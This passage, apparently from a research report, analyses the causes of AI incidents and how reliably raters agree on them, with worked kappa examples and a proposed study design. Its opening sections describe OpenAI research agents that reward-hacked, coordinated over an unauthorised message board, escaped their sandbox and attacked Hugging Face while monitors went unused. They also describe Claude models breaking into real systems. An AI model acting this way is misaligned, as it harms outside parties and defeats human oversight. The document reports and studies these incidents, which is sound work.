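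| Help for agents with unrelated tasks | Goal misgeneralization | Rewards for multi-agent training, date not public, OpenAI | Possible | Retrain without the multi-agent tasks |
| Missed warnings and missing monitors | None of the three | OpenAI's incident response and monitoring plans, 2026 | Probable | Replay the early activity through the monitors |

The last row covers decisions by people. One OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that stopping it was unnecessary. OpenAI had software for monitoring its models' reasoning but did not run it on these evaluations. The company says the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

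The factors also depend on one another. The security flaws let the agents get out, but they tried because the unsolvable tasks gave them a reason to look for another route, and training had probably made them more likely to take one. The message board then spread each discovery to hundreds of agents, including some that would probably not have made it alone.

### Choosing a single label

If a database allowed only one label, a rater could defend any of the three. A rater could choose "malfunction" because the agents had no direct internet access and got out through flaws in the software. This attack would not have happened if the service had enforced its own rules. The evidence for the flaws is also the strongest in the record.

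A rater who chose "specification gap" could reply that a flaw causes no harm until someone exploits it. OpenAI had rewarded cheating in training, then gave the model tasks it may have had no legitimate way to complete. Another rater could point out that the instructions were clear and the agents knew they were breaking them. On this view, "goal misgeneralization" best describes agents that sacrificed their own tasks to help others attack a company that had nothing to do with the test.

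"Specification gap" is probably the best single label, because it covers the most factors and evidence from the training records supports it. But anyone searching for malfunctions would then miss the security flaws. "Malfunction" would be worse, because it implies that repairing the service is enough. OpenAI tried that in early July, but the agents got out again within days.

### How OpenAI and the investigators explain it

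OpenAI identifies four patterns of misaligned behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It also says it had not extended its strongest safeguards to all internal tests and had responded poorly to early warnings. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the incident as "an outlier scenario" that resulted from a rare and unexpected combination of events.

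Wijk and colleagues agree that the unsolvable tasks contributed, but they describe the agents' motive somewhat differently from OpenAI. OpenAI's technical report says that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues think that most agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers mattered less. An agent that studies the scorer is more clearly seeking the grade itself than one that steals answers. OpenAI's shorter account also describes the agents' interest in the scorer, so the accounts differ mostly in emphasis.

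The investigators do not explain how the model came to behave this way because that was outside their scope. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Their work therefore supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did, but not its account of the training. OpenAI's admission that it rewarded cheating is fairly credible because it is unflattering. Its claim that the problem began with a harmless generalization from teamwork is more convenient for the company and has had less outside scrutiny.

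The word "outlier" also needs qualification. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. In 25 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. METR chose the most interesting cases from its tests, so the list does not show how common such behaviour is. METR also scored the cases for severity, not cause. Although an attack by 700 agents may be rare, the list does suggest that it is not rare for agents to knowingly exceed their instructions.

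### What would identify the cause

A week after OpenAI disclosed its involvement, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate incidents like this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, they would need to rerun the models in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR recommends ablation, which means removing parts of the training data to see how they affect the model's behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues had transcripts and interviews, but could not rerun the research model or study its training data.

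Rerunning an incident can change its diagnosis. Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises because a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. In July 2026, Anthropic called three of these incidents closer to operational failures, since Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later restarted the models from points partway through the incidents and edited the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 behaved much the same when there were clearer signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to misalignment, specifically biased reasoning and recklessness. This counts against a pure malfunction but does not show whether a flawed reward or a wrongly learned goal was responsible.

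Searching the training data gives more direct evidence on that question. OpenAI found that cheating rose during training. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training transcripts, but the rate did not rise, which suggests that training did not directly reward it. A rising rate is evidence for a specification gap but not proof, because unrewarded habits can also become more common during training.

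Removing training data is a more direct test. OpenAI could train three copies of a checkpoint from before the cheating increased. One would use the original data, another would leave out every episode in which cheating earned a reward, and a control would leave out the same number of ordinary episodes. OpenAI could then test all three on the ExploitGym tasks in a secure sandbox with simulated outside companies.

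If only the copy without the rewarded cheats became much less willing to attack those companies, that would favour a specification gap. If it remained just as willing, that would favour goal misgeneralization, because the remaining feedback was correct as far as anyone could tell. But the search might have missed some rewarded cheats, and those could be enough to produce the habit. OpenAI could check by removing half of the known cases, then all of them. If willingness fell steadily as more were removed, the undetected cases might account for the willingness that remained.

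Finding out why the agents helped each other needs a different experiment. OpenAI could remove the rare episodes that rewarded improvised communication, then train one copy of the model with the approved multi-agent tasks and another without them. If only the copy trained on those tasks showed unauthorised communication, correct feedback would have produced it, which would be strong evidence for goal misgeneralization. OpenAI has moved the research model's checkpoints to restricted storage, so it could still run these experiments, but outsiders would need its permission.

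## Measuring whether raters agree

A second rater with the same reports might label some factors in the Hugging Face record differently. If labels depend heavily on who assigns them, a database's count of malfunctions or specification gaps reflects its raters as much as the AI systems. Researchers check for this by having two or more people label the same incidents independently and comparing the results.

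### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is the share of incidents that get the same label from both raters. It is too generous, because people who guess will sometimes match. If two raters each call 90% of incidents malfunctions and pick them at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement. *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

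Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa for ordered scales. It counts a small difference between ratings, such as 2 versus 3 for the same harm, as less disagreement than a large one. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, but it works with any number of raters and with missing labels.

Suppose two raters label 100 incidents. In this invented table, the rows are rater A's labels and the columns are rater B's.

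| | B: malfunction | B: specification gap | B: goal misgeneralization | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: malfunction | 30 | 4 | 1 | 35 |
| A: specification gap | 5 | 25 | 10 | 40 |
| A: goal misgeneralization | 0 | 11 | 14 | 25 |
| Total | 35 | 40 | 25 | 100 |

The raters agree on the 30 + 25 + 14 = 69 incidents on the diagonal, so *P*ₒ is 0.69. Both use "malfunction" for 35% of incidents, "specification gap" for 40% and "goal misgeneralization" for 25%, so chance alone would give:

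*P*ₑ = 0.35² + 0.40² + 0.25² = 0.345

Kappa is therefore (0.69 − 0.345) / (1 − 0.345), or 0.53. On a widely used scale, which MIT also applies, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect".

The raters agree well on which incidents are malfunctions but much less on how to separate specification gaps from goal misgeneralization, a difference the overall kappa doesn't show. If we merge those last two labels into "not a malfunction", the raters agree on 90 incidents, compared with 54.5 expected by chance, and kappa rises to 0.78.

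That leaves 60 incidents that neither rater called a malfunction. The raters agree on 39 of these, or 65%, but they would agree on about 52% by chance, so kappa is only 0.28. Of the 31 disagreements in the whole table, 21 are between a specification gap and goal misgeneralization. A study that published only the overall kappa of 0.53 would make the raters look moderately reliable at everything, when they identify malfunctions reliably but are poor at telling specification gaps from goal misgeneralization.

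Merging labels is also an easy way to make a taxonomy look better. Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether incident categories can be mutually exclusive and cover every case without becoming too broad to be informative.

### Small samples and rare labels

Kappa is an estimate, and with few incidents it can be a poor one. An approximate 95% interval for *n* incidents is:

*κ* ± 1.96 × √(*P*ₒ(1 − *P*ₒ) / *n*) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

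For the whole invented table, this gives a range of 0.39 to 0.67. For the 60 incidents in the harder comparison, it gives 0.03 to 0.53, so the raters' agreement could be barely above chance or moderate. In a real example, *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of security risks with a ranking based on incidents. Weighted kappa was 0.20 across 17 risks, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The interval includes zero, so agreement between the rankings may be no better than chance.

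Rare labels cause another problem. Suppose two raters decide whether each of 100 incidents is goal misgeneralization. Both say yes to one incident, only rater A says yes to two more, only rater B says yes to another three, and both say no to the remaining 94. They agree 95% of the time. But rater A said yes to 3% of incidents and rater B to 4%, so chance would give:

*P*ₑ = (0.03 × 0.04) + (0.97 × 0.96) = 0.932

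Kappa is 0.26. The low figure is reasonable because the raters agreed on only one of the six incidents that either of them picked out. It is also fragile, since changing one of rater B's answers to match rater A's would raise kappa to 0.48.

Misaligned goals account for under 1% of MIT's labels, so a random sample of 100 incidents would contain about one. To measure agreement on rare causes, researchers have to deliberately include more incidents with those causes.

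### Studies that used public reports

In a June 2026 MIT pilot, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research labelled 10 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They had to rely on the database's reports and ignore anything else they knew. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.31 for the severity of harm, which they rated for ten types of harm per incident, and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU AI Act.

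Neither figure measures agreement about causes. The pilot included MIT's causal taxonomy, which covers the entity, intent and timing behind a harm, but its results for that taxonomy are a count of exact matches across 30 ratings, without kappa. Raters can often match on this taxonomy by chance. If two raters answered at random in the same proportions as MIT's labels for the whole database, about 67% of their answers would match, mainly because nearly every incident is labeled "post-deployment".

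The largest test of failure labels is in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which covers 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. Two coders independently labelled a random 150 of them, and the researchers measured agreement before any discussion. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the main failure mode. Cohen's kappa was 0.58 for a yes-or-no flag on incidents where the worst harm was plausible but unconfirmed.

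By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat every finding that relies on failure modes as provisional. Their coders disagreed most about whether a deployment had violated social norms or broken regulations, and whether a use was improper or malicious. The system's output could be identical for improper and malicious uses, so the label depends on what the user meant to do.

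In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) sorted 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database into types of failure that software developers had described in interviews. An incident could have several labels. Two researchers labelled 50 incidents, discussed them, did the same with another 50, and reached a kappa of 0.71. They then labelled the rest in batches of 100, resolving disagreements as they went, so the kappa does not measure agreement across all 874 incidents.

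In their results, half of the incidents involved unreliable model behaviour, but only four (0.5%) involved problems with the data used for a model's initial training. The researchers attribute the low numbers for data problems to the database's focus on what users see. A single kappa for the whole taxonomy gives little information about whether two people would pick out the same four incidents.

Agreement was higher in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), although it also relied on public reports. The study examined 695 incidents in which something went wrong between an AI agent and the people using or encountering it. Two researchers independently labelled the failure modes in 139 incidents, and kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the 12 modes. A separate kappa of 0.85, based on 50 candidates, measures only agreement on whether an incident belonged in the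 study.

Wang and colleagues based each mode on evidence visible in the reports rather than on inferred intentions or mental states. "Insufficient control", for example, means that users could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent. One of their examples is the Replit database deletion. Two raters can agree on that label from the news coverage without knowing why the agent deleted the database. The mode with the lowest kappa, 0.74, was an agent's behaviour drifting over time from its role or from what the user wants.

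The only perfect score, a kappa of 1.00, comes from Bajaj's *Evaluation Blindness* (2026). Bajaj and an outside engineer sorted the same 20 incidents into six classes and agreed on all of them. The engineer worked from short incident descriptions and the class definitions, without seeing Bajaj's labels. The labels were therefore independent, but both raters depended on the same summary of each case. Bajaj discloses that the engineer also wrote one of the studies the paper cites.

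Two raters who agree on all 20 incidents in a sample may still disagree on others. If they disagreed on 14% of all such incidents, they would have about a 5% chance of agreeing on all 20. With the paper's chance agreement of 0.21, that disagreement rate would give a kappa of about 0.82.

### Studies with internal records

Studies have reported high agreement among raters who had access to post-mortems or full logs. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, two researchers coded 150 incidents that already had a documented root cause and reached a kappa of 0.84 after two rounds of reconciling their labels. The paper also cites a kappa of 0.88 for a taxonomy that other researchers built from more than 1,600 records of AI agents working together.

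Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) had the best access to records. They work at Microsoft, and for *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* they used post-mortems, logs and incident tickets to study 156 serious failures in a service that runs language models for customers. Two raters tested a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents and revised it. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each.

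To check the labels, the team relabelled 31 randomly chosen incidents. Kappa was 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.00. The paper reports raw agreement of about 90%, but because about 60% of the incidents were in one category, a kappa of 0.89 probably means that 29 of the 31 labels matched, or about 94%.

The four categories were infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) and operations. Most of the problems they cover are crashes, timeouts, faulty computers and wrong settings. Many would count as malfunctions in the sense used here, so the 0.89 measures how well engineers can tell where a service failed. It is almost no evidence of whether they could distinguish a flawed reward from a wrongly learned goal.

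*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), a smaller study, examined cases where AI judges wrongly passed or failed an agent's work on a phone. Two raters sorted 30 of these errors into seven root causes, using complete records of the task, the correct outcome, the agent's steps and the judges' reasoning. They agreed on 29, for a kappa of 0.96. The paper attributes this agreement to categories defined by concrete, observable behaviour.

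### Why the figures differ

The table puts the human results side by side.

| Study | Material | What raters chose | When measured | Incidents compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Public reports | Severity of harm; EU risk level | Before discussion | 10 | 0.31; 0.56 (weighted kappa) |
| Jiao and colleagues | Public reports | Main failure mode | Before discussion | 150 | 0.67 (alpha) |
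| Gao and colleagues | Public reports | Types of failure, several allowed | After two rounds with discussion | 50 per round | 0.71 |
| Wang and colleagues | Public reports | Breakdowns between people and agents, several allowed | Before discussion | 139 | 0.74–0.93 |
| Bajaj | Short descriptions | Class of system failure | Before discussion | 20 | 1.00 |
| *Compound AI System Reliability* | Documented root causes | Where the failure began | After two rounds of reconciliation | 150 | 0.84 |
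| Ranganathan and colleagues | Internal records | Which part of the service failed | After a pilot and a revised rulebook | 31 | 0.89 |
| *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* | Full task records | Why an AI judge was wrong | Independent labels | 30 | 0.96 |

Better records probably explain part of why the studies with internal material all scored above 0.80, but some of that advantage is artificial. When a post-mortem names a cause, two raters who read it only have to put the same conclusion in the same category. Their agreement doesn't show whether two investigators starting from the raw logs would have reached that conclusion.

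Public reports also don't always produce poor agreement. The most useful comparison is between the studies by Jiao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, because both measured agreement on about 150 incidents from public collections before raters discussed them. Wang and colleagues found clearly higher agreement. Their categories describe what people could see or do when an agent failed, whereas some of Jiao and colleagues' categories depend on a user's intentions or on which rule a company should have followed.

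The two studies also differ in how many failure modes they allowed per incident. Jiao and colleagues allowed only one main mode. If two coders both notice a malicious user and a weak safeguard but differ on which matters more, they count as disagreeing even though they agree about what happened. Wang and colleagues allowed several modes and calculated a separate kappa for each. Their two raters had also revised the definitions together over more than 16 rounds, so they had far more practice than most people who would use the taxonomy.

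Discussion raises agreement for good and bad reasons. It can expose a vague definition, which the team then clarifies in the written rules. It can also lead one rater to give way to the other, or leave the raters with shared understandings they never write down. Agreement measured after discussion is therefore a poor guide to how a new rater would apply the rules. The best test is to finalize the rules, then have new raters apply them to new incidents.

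Sample size also explains some of the spread. The results from samples of 10, 20, 30 and 31 incidents include both the lowest and the highest in the table. There are too few studies, and they differ in too many ways, to tell how much each explanation contributes.

The pattern suggests that raters should agree fairly well on malfunctions if they have logs and a written design, because they are looking for the part that departed from the design. They will probably agree less when choosing between a specification gap and goal misgeneralization, because that choice depends on what training rewarded and what goal the system learned, which is closer to judging a motive than to finding a location. The invented table has this pattern, but nobody knows whether real raters would produce similar numbers.

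### Language models as raters

The language model that labels incidents for MIT's tracker needs the same kind of check as a human rater. In an early account, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) reported that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20% of spot-checked incidents. Some of the larger differences came from sparse or inconsistent reports.

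The 2026 pilot compared eight models' labels with the consensus that the two human reviewers reached after discussing their own. On the causal taxonomy, every model agreed with the consensus clearly more often than the reviewers had agreed with each other. On EU risk levels, four of the eight models had a negative weighted kappa. After MIT clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the reviewers on all five taxonomies.

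Comparing a model's agreement with the consensus to two reviewers' agreement with each other favours the model. Suppose each reviewer is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent. They will agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. A model that is also right 80% of the time will match a correct consensus in 80% of cases, so it would appear to beat the human baseline by 12 percentage points despite being no more accurate than either reviewer. A fairer test would compare the model and each reviewer with labels from a separate group of experts.

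MIT also wrote the clarifications after looking at errors on the same 10 incidents it used for the final score, so the improvement may not carry over to other incidents. MIT plans to hold back some human-reviewed cases for future checks.

A model can also give consistent ratings that are wrong. MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents. On average, Opus 4.6 gave the same rating 94% of the time and Haiku 4.5 69%. A model that always treats the word "glitch" as evidence of a malfunction would score 100% on this test. Two models may share such habits if they learned from similar text, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a rating is right than agreement between two people with different backgrounds.

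A newer model would probably read the reports more carefully, but it can't examine a reward function that the reports leave out. An automated rater should be able to answer "cannot tell" about the three causes. Otherwise it will assign confident labels without enough evidence, and do so much faster than people can.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Two raters can agree and both be wrong. If a newspaper blames a "software malfunction" and both raters copy the phrase, their labels will match even if the real cause was something else. Raters can also reach perfect agreement simply by calling every incident a malfunction. Kappa offers some protection against this, because expected agreement is then also 100%, which makes kappa undefined (zero divided by zero).

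Raters can agree because they share a rule that has little to do with an incident's cause. When an incident had several contributing factors, Ranganathan and colleagues chose the one that came first in the incident summary. This makes labelling consistent, but the label depends on which factor the summary's writer happened to mention first.

In another example from Bajaj, two of the 20 incidents involved legal advice or citations that a language model had made up. The mechanism suggested one class and the legal consequences another, and both raters chose by consequence. That choice is defensible for that taxonomy, but their agreement does not help explain why the model invented the citations. Bajaj also wrote a simple program that looks for keywords in the incident descriptions, and it matched Bajaj's own labels on 49 of 50 incidents. The program had no other evidence about causes, and Bajaj,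 who developed the keywords on the same incidents, presents the result only as a consistency check.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement because it can set a minimum error rate. If two raters judge the same factor against the same reference specification, and only one label can be right, at least one of them is wrong whenever they differ. The raters in the invented table disagree on 31 of 100 incidents, so they made at least 31 errors in 200 labels, an average error rate of at least 15.5%. Their agreement on the other 69 incidents doesn't limit the number of errors, since both raters could be wrong about all of them.

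To measure accuracy, researchers need incidents whose cause they know without relying on raters. They can know the cause in a few real cases where a company reran the system, and in experiments where researchers built the failure themselves.

### The missing three-way test

No published study appears to have measured whether raters agree when choosing between malfunction, specification gap and goal misgeneralization. The closest evidence is Shah's informal quiz of alignment researchers, which covered only the last two causes and did not produce a kappa.

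Pairs of independent annotators produced the CSET labels, and the first CSET taxonomy has a field for causes. But the AI Incident Database shows only one merged set of labels for that taxonomy, so outsiders cannot tell where the annotators first disagreed. If CSET still has the separate labels, it could calculate agreement on the choice between "specification" and "robustness", although both options mix several of the causes defined here.

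The second CSET taxonomy has the opposite problem. The database publishes separate pages for individual annotators, including AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* and AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, but the taxonomy has no field for the cause of a failure. It does ask some questions that a rater has to settle first:

- Did the incident involve an AI system?
- Can the technology be directly and clearly linked to the harm?
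- Did somebody build or deploy the system to cause harm?
- How much could the system do without a human?

A researcher could pair the annotators' answers by incident number and calculate kappa for each question. Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with these classifications in 2024, which is enough for a reasonable estimate on the common answers. If annotators often disagree about whether the technology contributed to the harm, they are unlikely to agree on why it did. High agreement would be less informative, because these questions are easier than the choice between causes. The researcher would also need to ask CSET whether annotators changed their answers during peer review, since that would inflate the measured agreement.

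In the instructions for this taxonomy, annotators are warned that they will probably not have enough information to fill in the field on AI tools and methods, which includes options such as reinforcement learning. The field for abnormal operating conditions is "most often blank". A rater who doesn't know whether a system learned from rewards, or whether conditions had changed, has almost no basis for identifying goal misgeneralization.

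### A study that would measure it

A proper test needs many examples of specification gaps and goal misgeneralization, the two causes that are hard to separate. Two raters would need about 375 incidents that neither called a malfunction to estimate the 0.28 in the invented table to within 0.1. Far fewer public incidents than that have detailed post-mortems, so researchers would have to construct most of the cases.

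Researchers could set up 30 simulated environments and produce six failures in each, for 180 cases. In each environment, one failure would come from a broken component, one from a lack of ability, two from a flawed reward and two from a wrong goal learned under a correct reward. These failures should look alike from the outside, as the delivery robot's accidents do. Before using a case, the researchers would confirm its cause by restoring the component, correcting the reward or widening the training, and checking that the failure disappeared. For a lack of ability, they would check that the system could not do the task in those conditions.

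The study would also include 36 real incidents with published post-mortems, because simulated agents are simpler than commercial systems. It could then proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the question.** Name the factor to be explained in each constructed case and the specification to judge it against. For real incidents, let raters choose the reference specification and record it, so that the analysis can separate disagreements about the reference from disagreements about the cause.
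2. **Vary the evidence.** Prepare three versions of each constructed case. The first is a news-style account of the behaviour. The second adds component logs and written requirements. The third also includes the reward function, scored training examples and the results of reruns. Real incidents would have two versions, the news coverage and the post-mortem, with any stated diagnosis removed.
3. **Recruit raters who did not write the definitions.** With 27 raters, three different people could label each version of each case. Everyone would label 60 constructed cases and eight real ones, and nobody would see two versions of the same case.
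4. **Collect labels before discussion.** The options would be malfunction, specification gap, goal misgeneralization, capability failure, another cause and "cannot tell". Raters would also give their confidence and the evidence that decided the matter.
5. **Report more than one number.** Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for all the labels, kappa for each label against the rest, and agreement on the cases built as specification gaps or goal misgeneralization. Give intervals for each, and compare the labels on constructed cases with the known causes.

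This design has 120 cases of the two causes that are hard to separate. If raters did about as well as in the invented table, the 95% interval for agreement between one pair of raters would be roughly 0.18 either way, and a third rater would narrow it somewhat. That is enough to tell poor agreement from good, but not to detect small differences in agreement between versions of the definitions.

Researchers should count "cannot tell" as an answer and report how often raters chose it. Leaving those cases out would raise agreement by removing the hard ones. "Cannot tell" will often be the right answer when raters have only a news-style account, so a rater who chooses it then and identifies the cause from the full records is doing well.

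Researchers could have language models label the same cases several times each, then compare those labels with individual raters' labels and with the known causes. The constructed cases would be especially useful here because they cannot have been in a model's training data, whereas the model may have memorized a famous incident and its published explanation.

The remedy would depend on the results. If agreement and accuracy were low with news accounts but high with full records, the definitions would be usable and databases would need better evidence. If raters confused flawed rewards with wrongly learned goals even with the reward function and the reruns, the definitions or the raters' training would need work. If they agreed with one another but not with the known causes, they would probably be using the same mistaken rule, which their written reasons could help identify.
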